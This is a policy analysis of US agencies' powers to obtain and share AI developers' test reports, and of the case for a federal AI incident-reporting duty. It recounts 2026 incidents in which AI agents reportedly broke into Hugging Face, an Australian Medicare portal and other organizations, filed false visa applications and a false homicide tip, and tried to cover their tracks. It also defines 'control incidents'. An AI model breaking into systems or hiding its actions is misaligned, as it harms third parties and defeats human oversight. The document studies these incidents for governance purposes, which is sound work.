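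A keyword search is better for counting the companies that mention a risk than for assessing whether their disclosures are useful. Most of the 7,000 companies also use AI rather than develop it, and an official learns nothing about frontier models from a supermarket's warning that its chatbot might give bad advice. Still, the study is good evidence that companies with a general duty to disclose risks add a topic quickly once others do, but add details much more slowly.

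### Do the warnings mean anything?

Thezvi's close reading of Anthropic's prospectus calls filings of this kind mostly repetitive boilerplate and accuses the company of playing down the danger. Nolan, by contrast, thought the prospectus contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. They disagree because they use different standards. Anthropic's warnings are extraordinary compared with those of a normal company, but mild compared with Amodei's public estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity.

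David Hsu, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that the issue goes beyond ordinary technology risk because the consequences could affect all of society. Securities law has no good way to address such consequences, for the reason the worked example shows. Anthropic can warn of "existential risks to humanity", but it still has to explain them as a threat to its business.

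A company can be sued for what it writes in a prospectus, which is a better answer to the complaint about boilerplate. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can recover losses if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they show they investigated properly. Congress protects many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

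In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, reasoning that a company can mislead people by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2018 Google had discovered a bug that exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosing the bug would attract regulators. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

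A developer would make a similar mistake if it warned that its agents "could" enter other people's systems when they already had. Legal liability for such a warning may be why Anthropic described its four test incidents instead of relying on a general warning.

The threat of lawsuits can also make filings worse, since lawyers are more likely to get into trouble for leaving out a risk than for mentioning it deep in a long document. That threat may be weakening. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer hold up a listing because the company requires shareholders to settle disputes in private arbitration. If a developer adopted such a rule and the courts upheld it, shareholders would find it harder to bring a joint claim, and the public would see less of the evidence.

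### What companies may leave out

A listed company has to file its most important contracts, but it can black out terms that are immaterial and that it normally keeps private. Since 2019 it has been able to do this without the SEC's prior permission, though SEC staff can ask to see the full text. A developer could black out the location of a data center, for example, or the type of chips it will receive.

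Classified information is subject to a stricter rule. Companies must leave it out of their filings and file a statement from the responsible department confirming that it is classified or awaiting a classification decision. If the government classified the results of its own tests on a new Claude model, Anthropic could not publish them even if they were plainly material. But a developer can't classify its own test results to avoid embarrassment, because only the government can classify information, and only if it controls the information or has an interest in it.

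Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act excuses companies from the rules on accurate books and internal accounting controls when they are helping the government with national security. The head of an agency must issue a written directive with the president's authority, and it expires after a year unless renewed. The agency must also send the congressional intelligence committees an annual summary. A developer doing secret work for an intelligence agency could use such a directive to disguise the payments in its accounts, but the provision does not give it general permission to lie to investors.

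The four-day deadline for cyber incidents also has an exception. The Attorney General can delay a report for up to 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and can extend the delay to as much as 120 days in extraordinary cases. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T told the public in July. To get a delay, a company has to explain the incident to the government first, so a developer that wanted to keep a theft of model weights quiet would have a strong reason to call the FBI within days.

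## Can information held by these agencies reach national security officials?

Information held by these agencies can sometimes reach national security officials, but this depends more on which agency holds it than on how dangerous it is. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and concludes in an internal report that the model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) who want to read the report have a legal way to get it from CFIUS or the SEC if either has a copy, but they will usually need the developer's permission to get it from the FTC.

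### If the FTC gets the report in an investigation

The FTC would probably obtain the report through a civil investigative demand, like the ones CBS News reported in October. An FTC official called a custodian takes charge of it. Under the confidentiality rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, only authorized FTC staff may examine it without the developer's consent. The agency's rules, published in the eCFR, also allow access for consultants and contractors who have agreed in writing to keep it secret. The public cannot get it through a freedom of information request, and an FTC employee who publishes it without authority risks a $5,000 fine and a year in prison.

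A federal law enforcement agency can get a copy of the report from the FTC if it asks in writing and certifies that it will keep the report confidential and use it only for law enforcement. It also has to describe the enforcement work and explain why the report is relevant. The FTC sends the developer a copy of this certificate when it grants the request, unless the agency asks it not to.

The *Federal Trade Commission Operating Manual*, in a version archived in 2009, defines a law enforcement purpose to include any investigation that might lead to a criminal, civil or administrative proceeding. The FBI could qualify if it were investigating a hack carried out with the model, and the Commerce Department could probably request the report while investigating an illegal export. But an NSA analyst who wants to know how good AI models are getting at hacking isn't conducting that kind of investigation.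 The CIA would find it even harder to qualify, because federal law denies it law enforcement powers.

An intelligence or defense agency that is not enforcing a law therefore needs the developer's consent to get the report under the FTC's ordinary sharing rules. The agency can write to the FTC's general counsel, but the same confidentiality rules govern the answer. The FBI can't freely forward its copy either, because it must follow the same conditions as the FTC.

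Other laws might still allow the FTC to share this information, since its confidentiality rules leave in force any other statute that authorizes it to share information with a federal agency. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 gives the homeland security secretary access to other agencies' information about terrorist threats and the country's vulnerability to them, which might include a report that a model can attack power stations. A provision of the 2001 Patriot Act lets investigators pass foreign intelligence from a criminal investigation to intelligence officials, which might help if the FBI obtained the report while pursuing foreign hackers. There appears to be no public example of anyone using either law to share an FTC file, and the FTC's lawyers might doubt that such general provisions override a specific promise of secrecy.

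Under the manual, FTC staff may still privately tell another government agency that an investigation exists, who its target is, and what kind of practices and information it involves. Ferguson sits on the White House task force, which, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, is led by the Director of National Intelligence. He could therefore tell his colleagues there that the FTC has a worrying test report, but he could not give them the report. Once the NSA knows that the report exists, it can ask the developer for it.

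### Congress can ask for it too

Neither the confidentiality rules nor the Freedom of Information Act allows the FTC to withhold the report from Congress. Either chamber, or any committee or subcommittee, can request it, and the FTC must immediately tell the developer about the request. The commissioners must formally authorize the release. They can ask the committee to keep the report confidential, but they have little power to enforce this.

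Members of Congress do not have this right as individuals. Under the manual, even a committee chair writing on his or her own behalf gets the same treatment as a member of the public. The intelligence committees could ask for the report and discuss it with the NSA in a closed session, but this would be a slow way to warn anyone about a new hacking tool. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so developers will probably get more requests.

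### If the FTC gets the report in a study

The rules for a section 6(b) study are in a different part of the statute but have almost the same effect. The developer has to mark the report confidential. Under U.S. Code's *Title 15, Commerce and Trade*, the FTC may share trade secrets and confidential commercial information with other federal agencies only for law enforcement, with the same kind of certification.

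The report would almost certainly count as one or the other. If the FTC disagreed, it would have to give the developer at least 10 days' notice before disclosing the report, and the developer could ask a federal court to stop it.

The part of the statute that governs studies also has an exception that lets the FTC give another federal agency company-level data for "economic, statistical, or policymaking purposes only". It is doubtful that the FTC can still use this exception, because it covers only information collected under a particular provision on government questionnaires, which Congress replaced in 1980. If the exception does still work, the Defense Department could argue that it needs the test results to make policy on AI.

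It may be easier to bring an expert to the document. The FTC could hire a specialist in AI and hacking as a consultant, or the president could lend it one from the Defense Department. The specialist could read the document and explain it to FTC lawyers, but could not take the details back to the Pentagon.

### If CFIUS gets the report

Suppose a Gulf fund wants an observer seat on the developer's board, and CFIUS asks what the unreleased model can do. The developer sends CFIUS the test report and can prevent the fund from seeing it, because CFIUS tells companies to mark anything one party to a deal wants to keep from the other.

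CFIUS lists nine departments and offices whose officials can take part in its reviews, including Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Energy. The National Security Council participates as an observer. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the FBI is part of the Justice Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* explains that the Director of National Intelligence also receives the notices companies file and provides the threat analysis for each review. Several security agencies might therefore see these notices without making a special request.

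The Treasury Secretary, who chairs CFIUS, has to authorize disclosure to anyone else in government. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets the chair share information that is important to the committee's national security analysis or actions with any domestic government body or the government of an ally, but only as far as national security requires. According to Counsel Stack, the law defines national security to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, so the chair could probably send the test report to the officials who help power companies defend their networks. The regulation does not require the chair to tell the developer.

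It is less clear whether a member agency can use the report for something unrelated to the foreign investment. For example, a Defense Department official who reads it during the review might want to use it to decide which AI models the military should buy.

The official could point out that the confidentiality rule mainly forbids making a filing public, and that colleagues in the same department are not the public. Justice Department lawyers took a similar view of an older export control law. *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the law's secrecy provision kept company information from the public but not from other federal agencies, including intelligence agencies. The department's 1985 opinion *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984*, available on vLex, described a general presumption that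 agencies may freely share the information they obtain.

The best argument that CFIUS member agencies can't share filings freely is that Congress wrote a specific rule, with conditions, for sharing CFIUS information within the government. That rule would have little point if each agency could pass filings to whomever it liked. CFIUS's public guidance doesn't address other uses of filings by member agencies, and no court appears to have settled the question.

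A use connected with national security is probably lawful if the chair approves it and the information matters to CFIUS's own work. Using the report to choose suppliers looks much more doubtful. The regulation separately permits disclosure of information relevant to "any administrative or judicial action or proceeding", and the Commerce Department might use that exception to bring the report into an export control case. Whatever the rules are, an official who has read the report will remember it and can ask the developer about the model at a meeting on another subject.

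### If the SEC gets the report

A developer would be very unlikely to publish the report in a prospectus, where anyone could read it, including the NSA and Chinese intelligence. But the SEC might get the report privately, for example by subpoena if it suspected the developer of lying to investors about safety. SEC staff reviewing a draft prospectus might also ask to see the evidence behind a claim. The developer can usually get this supporting material back after the review if it requests its return when submitting it.

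The SEC has broad power to share nonpublic files. Section 24(c) of the Securities Exchange Act and SEC Rule 24c-1 let it give them to any federal agency that shows it needs the information and promises to keep it confidential, even if that agency isn't enforcing a law. Most requests come from prosecutors and other financial regulators, but neither provision excludes the NSA.

The developer might never find out that the SEC had shared the report. In a form attached to its subpoenas, the SEC warns that it often shares its files with other agencies, and that whether it has done so is generally a confidential matter between them. The SEC is much freer than the FTC to pass the report to an intelligence agency, but less likely to have a reason to ask the developer for it.

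| Where the report is | Can an intelligence agency that isn't enforcing a law get it? | Main provisions | What the developer is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation | Normally only with the developer's consent | 15 U.S.C. § 57b-2(b) | The FTC has to ask for consent |
| FTC study | Normally only with the developer's consent | 15 U.S.C. §§ 46(f) and 57b-2(c) | At least 10 days' notice if the FTC decides the report is not confidential |
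| CFIUS review | Yes, through the review or with the chair's approval | 50 U.S.C. § 4565(c) and 31 CFR § 800.802 | Nothing required |
| SEC, nonpublic file | Yes, if it shows a need and promises confidentiality | Securities Exchange Act § 24(c) and Rule 24c-1 | A general warning with the subpoena |

### The Trade Secrets Act

Officials at all three agencies must also follow the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets "to any extent not authorized by law" (quoted in the law blog Written Description, 2022). The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the employee's job.

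The Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosures that are not "authorized by law", so it does not forbid a disclosure that another statute permits. In *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999), the Justice Department concluded that the law authorized the regulator of two large mortgage companies to share their private information with other financial regulators, so the employees involved would not be committing a crime. The same reasoning should protect an SEC official who sends the test report to the NSA under Rule 24c-1, but it would not protect an FTC lawyer who emailed the report to a friend at the Pentagon.

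The president can sometimes authorize an agency to share company information. According to a summary by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the old export control law let the Commerce Secretary release such information to intelligence agencies after finding that withholding it would be against the national interest, and the president could direct the secretary to make that finding. The FTC's statute has no similar provision. The president can now fire commissioners who refuse to cooperate, but his orders cannot repeal the confidentiality rules Congress wrote.

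The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the Trade Secrets Act gives companies no private right to sue, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. The Act probably affects cautious employees more than it affects agencies. An employee could be prosecuted for wrongly sharing a report but commits no crime by wrongly withholding it, so a sensible employee with doubts will do nothing until a lawyer approves.

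### Would the readers understand it?

Suppose the developer reports that its model completed 12 of 20 simulated attacks. An FTC lawyer can compare that with what the company told customers, but would struggle to judge how worrying the result is. That depends on how many attempts the model had, whether anyone was defending the network and whether a human gave it hints. A model that needs a hundred easily detected attempts is much less useful to a spy than one that gets in undetected on the first.

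**The FTC** had 1,221 staff in May 2025, down from 1,315 at the start of the fiscal year, and Chairman Ferguson planned to reduce that to about 1,100. The agency set up an Office of Technology in February 2023, but most of its staff are lawyers, economists and investigators, and they have little experience with secret intelligence. The agency's manual lists the freedom of information exemption for classified documents among those that "rarely if ever apply to the Commission". FTC staff without security clearances could not see a classified assessment of how the model compares with the tools foreign hackers already use.

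The SEC is larger but has also lost staff. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, told Congress in June 2025 that it had about 4,200 employees, down from about 5,000 a year earlier. In February 2025 the agency created a unit of about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists for cyber and emerging technology cases. The unit's staff might well spot a false claim about an AI product, but their job is to catch fraud rather than to measure hacking skills.

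CFIUS is better equipped. Its reviewers need clearances because they work with classified threat analyses. They can also consult the Energy Department's national laboratories and the NSA. The Commerce Department, another member, runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. But CFIUS has had trouble matching its staff to its workload. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2018 that transactions rose 55 percent between 2011 and 2016, from 111 to 172, while the staff assigned to them across the member agencies grew 11 percent, from 83 to 92. Congress gave the committee more money and hiring powers that year. In April 2024 the GAO found that member agencies still did not regularly coordinate on how many people they needed to monitor mitigation agreements.

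These totals are dated and don't show how many people could evaluate the test report. Still, it is fairly clear that the people best able to interpret it work at the NSA, the national laboratories and the Commerce Department's testing center. CFIUS can bring them into a review, but the FTC, which has the broadest power to demand the report, cannot normally send it to them.

### Is tight confidentiality worth the cost?

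One argument for secrecy is that companies tell the government more when they trust it to be discreet. This is convincing for CFIUS, which relies heavily on voluntary filings and gives this as a reason for its strict confidentiality rules. A fund that expected its filing to circulate widely in Washington might restructure its investment to avoid a review. The argument is weaker for an FTC demand, which a court can enforce, but a developer still has some freedom in how it answers and in how frankly its engineers write the next test report.

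Sharing sensitive information with more agencies also raises the risk that it will be stolen. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and the three agencies have not always kept hackers out. In December 2024 the Treasury disclosed that hackers it linked to China had accessed some of its computers through a contractor's software, and CNN later reported that they had breached the office that handles CFIUS reviews. The SEC admitted in 2017 that hackers had broken into its filing system the year before and may have traded on what they found. Sending the test report to the NSA would create another copy that could be stolen, although the NSA probably protects its files better than the Treasury or the SEC does.

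Anthropic's lawsuit with the Defense Department over the supply-chain designation suggests another objection to letting the FTC share information freely. If the department could get Anthropic's answers to the FTC, it might use them against the company in court or to justify new restrictions. Anthropic would then have good reason to challenge every question, and a judge might wonder whether the FTC was protecting consumers or collecting evidence for the department.

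The case for sharing is that one government office can hold an urgent warning while the people who could act on it work in another. Withholding a document is hard to defend when it shows that a model can attack hospitals or power stations. The FTC can ask the developer for consent, and many developers would probably agree, especially if they had already let the government test the model under the voluntary arrangements of June 2026. But a developer that wanted to hide the results could refuse, so the FTC's rules work worst with the companies that security officials most need to know about.

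Congress could fix this with a fairly small change to the FTC's confidentiality rules. Congress could let the commissioners share evidence of a serious cyber, biological or model-weight theft risk with a short list of security agencies, and forbid those agencies to use it for buying decisions, licensing or lawsuits against the company. The FTC should also have to tell the developer what it has shared, no later than when any danger has passed, because a company can't enforce limits on the use of its secrets if it never learns who has them.

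## Would these powers have revealed the 2026 incidents in time, and is a new reporting duty needed?

The three powers probably would not have helped the US government learn of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 any sooner. Officials heard about them from a victim, from the developers or from the news. A federal duty to report incidents could speed this up, but a deadline alone would have saved less than two weeks in the cases whose dates are known, because the developers took much longer to notice what their models had done than to tell anyone about it.

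### Three incidents, and who knew about them

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an outside AI agent had broken into its systems, apparently without knowing whose agent it was. According to its August technical report, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an unnamed person who said OpenAI had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach. A company spokesperson confirmed that it had talked to law enforcement and other authorities. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which office heard first, or whether Hugging Face had called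 the FBI before making its announcement.

In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the Australian government in September. Three Democratic members of the House, Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, raised the incident in a letter to the heads of five AI companies, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. They complained that the agent had reached confidential data and that OpenAI had not reported it in time. They asked for a full list of such incidents by 2 October, so at least these three members of Congress knew about the portal by then. Australia is a close intelligence partner of the United States and may have told the US government earlier, but neither government appears to have said so.

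Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during tests dating back to April. The company discovered this only after the OpenAI incident and disclosed it on 30 July, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). The date it told the government does not seem to be public.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When Washington knew | Lag from event | How Washington learned |
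|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the hack); about 20 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 days at most for the hack; about 9 for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | June | No public date | By 2 October | At most 94 to 123 days | Unclear. Members of Congress cited it after OpenAI had told Canberra. |
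| Anthropic models enter three organizations | From April | Second half of July | By 30 July | At most 91 to 120 days for the first breach | Anthropic's disclosure, unless it told officials privately first |

Some lags are given as ranges because only the month of the event is public. Each lag is measured from the start of an incident to the latest date by which someone in the US government must have known about it, so the true lags could be shorter.

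Federal agencies were slow to notice incidents even when they were affected themselves. One of Anthropic's test models submitted a visa application through the State Department's website in May and 19 more in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department learned of them from Anthropic, which had found them in late September, so the first application probably went unnoticed for about four months. OpenAI said on 25 September that it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' behavior. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the SEC were affected. If so, the SEC was affected before it had received any public filing from OpenAI.

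### What the three powers would have added

The FTC would have been too slow even if it had acted on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement. A civil investigative demand sent that day with a 20-day deadline would have brought in documents by 5 August, about two weeks after OpenAI had spoken to officials. The demand would also have gone to the wrong company, because nobody had yet publicly connected OpenAI with the attack. The FTC actually sent its demands on 14 October, 95 days after the attack began. They may still produce a fuller account than OpenAI gave in July, which would help officials understand the causes.

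The FTC had no reason to ask about the other two incidents before someone disclosed them. A standing program of quarterly reports under section 6(b) would have had the best chance of revealing them. The report for April to June, due at the end of July, could have covered both if the companies had found them by then. Anthropic had only just done so. The Hugging Face attack would not have appeared until the next report, at the end of October.

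The Medicare portal's location in Australia would not have stopped the FTC from asking about it. Since 2006 the FTC Act has covered unfair or deceptive practices that affect foreigners if important parts of the conduct happened in the United States. The more likely obstacle is that an FTC lawyer writing questions about American consumers would not have thought to ask about a foreign government website.

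None of the incidents involved a foreign investment, so nobody had to file anything with CFIUS. If CFIUS had happened to be reviewing a foreign investor's stake in OpenAI that week, it could have sent OpenAI a question on Tuesday, 21 July and expected an answer by Friday, but OpenAI had already published the basic facts. A mitigation agreement would not have helped much either, since its reporting duties would concern the investor's access to technology. CFIUS looks for risks to the US from foreign investment, whereas in the Medicare case an American company's agent entered a foreign government's system.

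**Securities law.** OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in July. Each had sent the SEC a confidential draft prospectus in June, when Anthropic apparently did not know about its own breaches. Anthropic described the breaches in its public prospectus on 26 October, 179 to 208 days after the first one. OpenAI still has not published a prospectus.

Going public earlier would not have changed this much, because the SEC's four-day rule covers attacks on a company's own systems. A publicly traded victim might have had to report a material break-in, but Hugging Face was private, and an organization can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

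### The instruction of October 2026

In October, after Anthropic had disclosed the visa applications and the false homicide tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies to speed up their reporting (Axios, 9 October). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force, and FTC Chairman Ferguson is one of its three vice chairs.

According to RMF24's Polish account, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the force said that every AI developer must report security incidents immediately, repair the harm, and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It called reporting and repair a critical and mandatory national security duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the force's leaders as warning that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure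 to take responsibility" would not be tolerated.

No published account names a law that lets the force require this. The force is a group of advisers, and *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, points out that it is not a regulator. A president cannot create duties for private companies just by announcing them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The force's statement also seems to have included no penalty and no way to check compliance.

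Clayton's comments suggest that the instruction is not yet a legal requirement. On 17 October, about a week after the task force had called reporting mandatory, he used the visa applications to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

A developer would still be unwise to ignore the instruction, because Ferguson can investigate its safety claims and other departments can restrict its exports or stop buying its products. The instruction therefore works like the administration's other forms of pressure, and is most useful against companies officials already have reason to suspect.

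### What has happened since

The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day work period, which would end on 12 February 2027. The force put Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department and another of its vice chairs, in charge of designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.

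On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on what to do when an AI agent gets out of control. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), contains ten voluntary practices and defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. Such an event counts even if no outsider is affected. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

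National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that developers, after meeting any legal duties, voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI testing center and the NSA. The NSA could then get information directly from developers that it would struggle to get from the FTC. The article also expects the practices it recommends to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. If so, the FTC could cite specific steps in an order against a developer and avoid the vagueness that got its order against LabMD thrown out.

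The word "uninstructed" could let a developer leave the attack out of a voluntary report. Ferguson has said that the AI systems were following instructions. A lawyer might cite this against him and argue that an agent told to win a hacking test was following instructions when it attacked a real company, so the attack was not a control incident. The better reading is that OpenAI told its agents to hack only inside the test. Any mandatory rule should make explicit whether such an attack counts as a control incident.

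By mid-November, Michael was still reporting progress on the standards for developers, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had not announced any mandatory requirement. CNA's list of the milestones that the task force and the accord's signatories agreed to on 3 December covers auditors, board committees and internal controls, but not incident reporting.

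There is no good public evidence that the instruction has made companies report faster. Anthropic disclosed another incident in late October, but it was about to publish its prospectus.

### Relief for whom?

In November the task force also discussed protecting companies from legal trouble if they report attacks, but accounts differ on which companies. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, reports in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defenses were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack.

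Geller's version is probably more accurate. He quotes the force describing organizations that had reasonable protections until recently, which sounds like victims, and CNA's account is about banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure. Relief for victims would encourage a company like Hugging Face to come forward. It would not help OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attacks. Meanwhile, the FTC is demanding records from OpenAI and Anthropic.

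### What other reporting rules would have covered

If the 2023 executive order had still been in force, officials would have had a good chance of knowing about the unreleased OpenAI models that took part in the Hugging Face attack, because the order covered training and test results. It was not a system for alerting officials to incidents, however. The Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers trained powerful models, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024), a Greek news report.

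California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. California's law took effect in January 2026, before any of the three incidents, and requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. No federal law requires developers to send similar information to a federal agency, though the state can pass incident reports on to the federal government.

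| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would it have covered the three incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order under the Defense Production Act (revoked in January 2025) | Commerce Department | Commerce proposed quarterly reports in 2024 | No. It covered training, protection of weights and test results. |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Doubtful |
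| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. |
| Federal cyber reporting law of 2022 | CISA | 72 hours, once CISA's rules apply | Only if the victim ran critical infrastructure |

California's definition probably doesn't cover the three incidents. It covers loss of control of a model and theft of its weights only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the incidents seems to have come close to meeting these conditions.

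Only the last part of the definition might fit, which covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly tried to cover their tracks. California excludes behavior that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so it could argue that the exclusion applied, but a regulator could answer that the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. If California's law did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August to report, two weeks after it told the public.

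### Could officials manage with the laws they have?

The Trump administration is the main supporter of relying on existing law, and would rather hold developers responsible for harm than write new rules for them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that people at the laboratories must accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. In an interview on Lara Trump's program, reported by MeriTalk, Clayton said of agents that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

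The best argument for this position is that investigators already have strong tools and don't have to wait for Congress. The House members wrote in their letter that the break-ins would have been serious cybercrimes if a human had committed them. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional break-ins, so prosecutors might struggle to charge a company whose agent acted without instructions. But they don't need a winnable case to start investigating, and they can get a developer's logs in days with a grand jury subpoena. The Justice Department has also set up an AI task force that includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

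The SEC could also issue guidance on which AI incidents are material, as *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper's examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that a company must remedy for many customers. The SEC could do this under its existing rules, much faster than Congress could pass a law. But the proposal puts the quality of disclosure ahead of its frequency, which is better for investors than for anyone trying to contain a break-in. It also wouldn't cover OpenAI until the company goes public.

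Like an FTC demand, all these tools can be used only after someone knows about an incident. Holding companies responsible may even make them less willing to report. Part of the administration seems to accept this, since the officials Bloomberg cited in November thought the threat of enforcement could discourage companies from sharing important information.

### The case for a federal duty

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, wants stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers so that the government can see new capabilities and risks. Incident reports are also central to the pending FRONTIER Act. The heads of three leading laboratories have supported some kind of regulator, though they disagree about its form. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model's release. Demis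 Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under government oversight, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a US-led international forum.

All three incidents became public, but a developer that finds a break-in nobody else has noticed can often keep it quiet without breaking any federal law. Nobody knows how often this happens. A legal duty to report would matter most in these cases, and the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them late, are no evidence of what a less willing company would do.

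There is also a diplomatic argument for a reporting duty. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Delo's article points out that the US government can't pass on information it doesn't have, and that the White House accord neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets reporting deadlines.

A reporting duty would have to be well designed to bring incidents to light sooner than happened in 2026. If Congress had already required developers to report a break-in by their agents within 72 hours of discovering it, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report the Hugging Face attack, but it was already talking to officials by then. Anthropic found its breaches in the second half of July and disclosed them on 30 July, so the duty would have brought disclosure forward by less than two weeks. The Medicare portal incident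 might be an exception, if OpenAI discovered it in July or August and waited to report it.

The false homicide tip shows the same pattern. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and police heard about it in early October. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not shorten the first two months of that delay.

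So Congress would also have to require companies to look for incidents. If Anthropic had been required to check the logs of each hacking test within 30 days, it could have found its first breach by the end of May. The October guidance already recommends that developers monitor their agents and keep logs that nobody can secretly change. Making these practices law might help more than shortening a reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24.

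The government would also need staff to read the reports. Delo gives the annual budget of NIST's testing center as $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. The NIST center might be able to handle a few dozen serious incidents a year, but probably not every near-miss from every developer.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think a reporting duty on frontier developers would be too limited. They want independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them. They cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would be watching the logs of a model running on someone else's computer, so victims and outside researchers would have to report such incidents. Outsiders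 should therefore be able to report too, but that is little reason to delay a duty for the companies that do have logs.

### How narrow should a duty be?

Supporters of a narrow duty worry that a broad one would be vague and expensive and would discourage candor. They can cite the 2022 cyber reporting law as an example of vagueness. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, observed that four years after the law passed, the definition of which incidents companies must report was still not settled. It thought the framework's term "critical safety incident" risked the same problem, and that enforcing such rules depends on defining their terms.

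A duty broad enough to cover near-misses could overwhelm the people who read the reports. If a developer runs a million agent sessions a month and one in a thousand comes close to crossing a limit, the developer would have to send 1,000 reports a month. But Hoefer makes a strong case for collecting near-misses, because they reveal which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. Companies could address both concerns by reporting serious incidents individually and near-misses as regular totals, with a few detailed examples.

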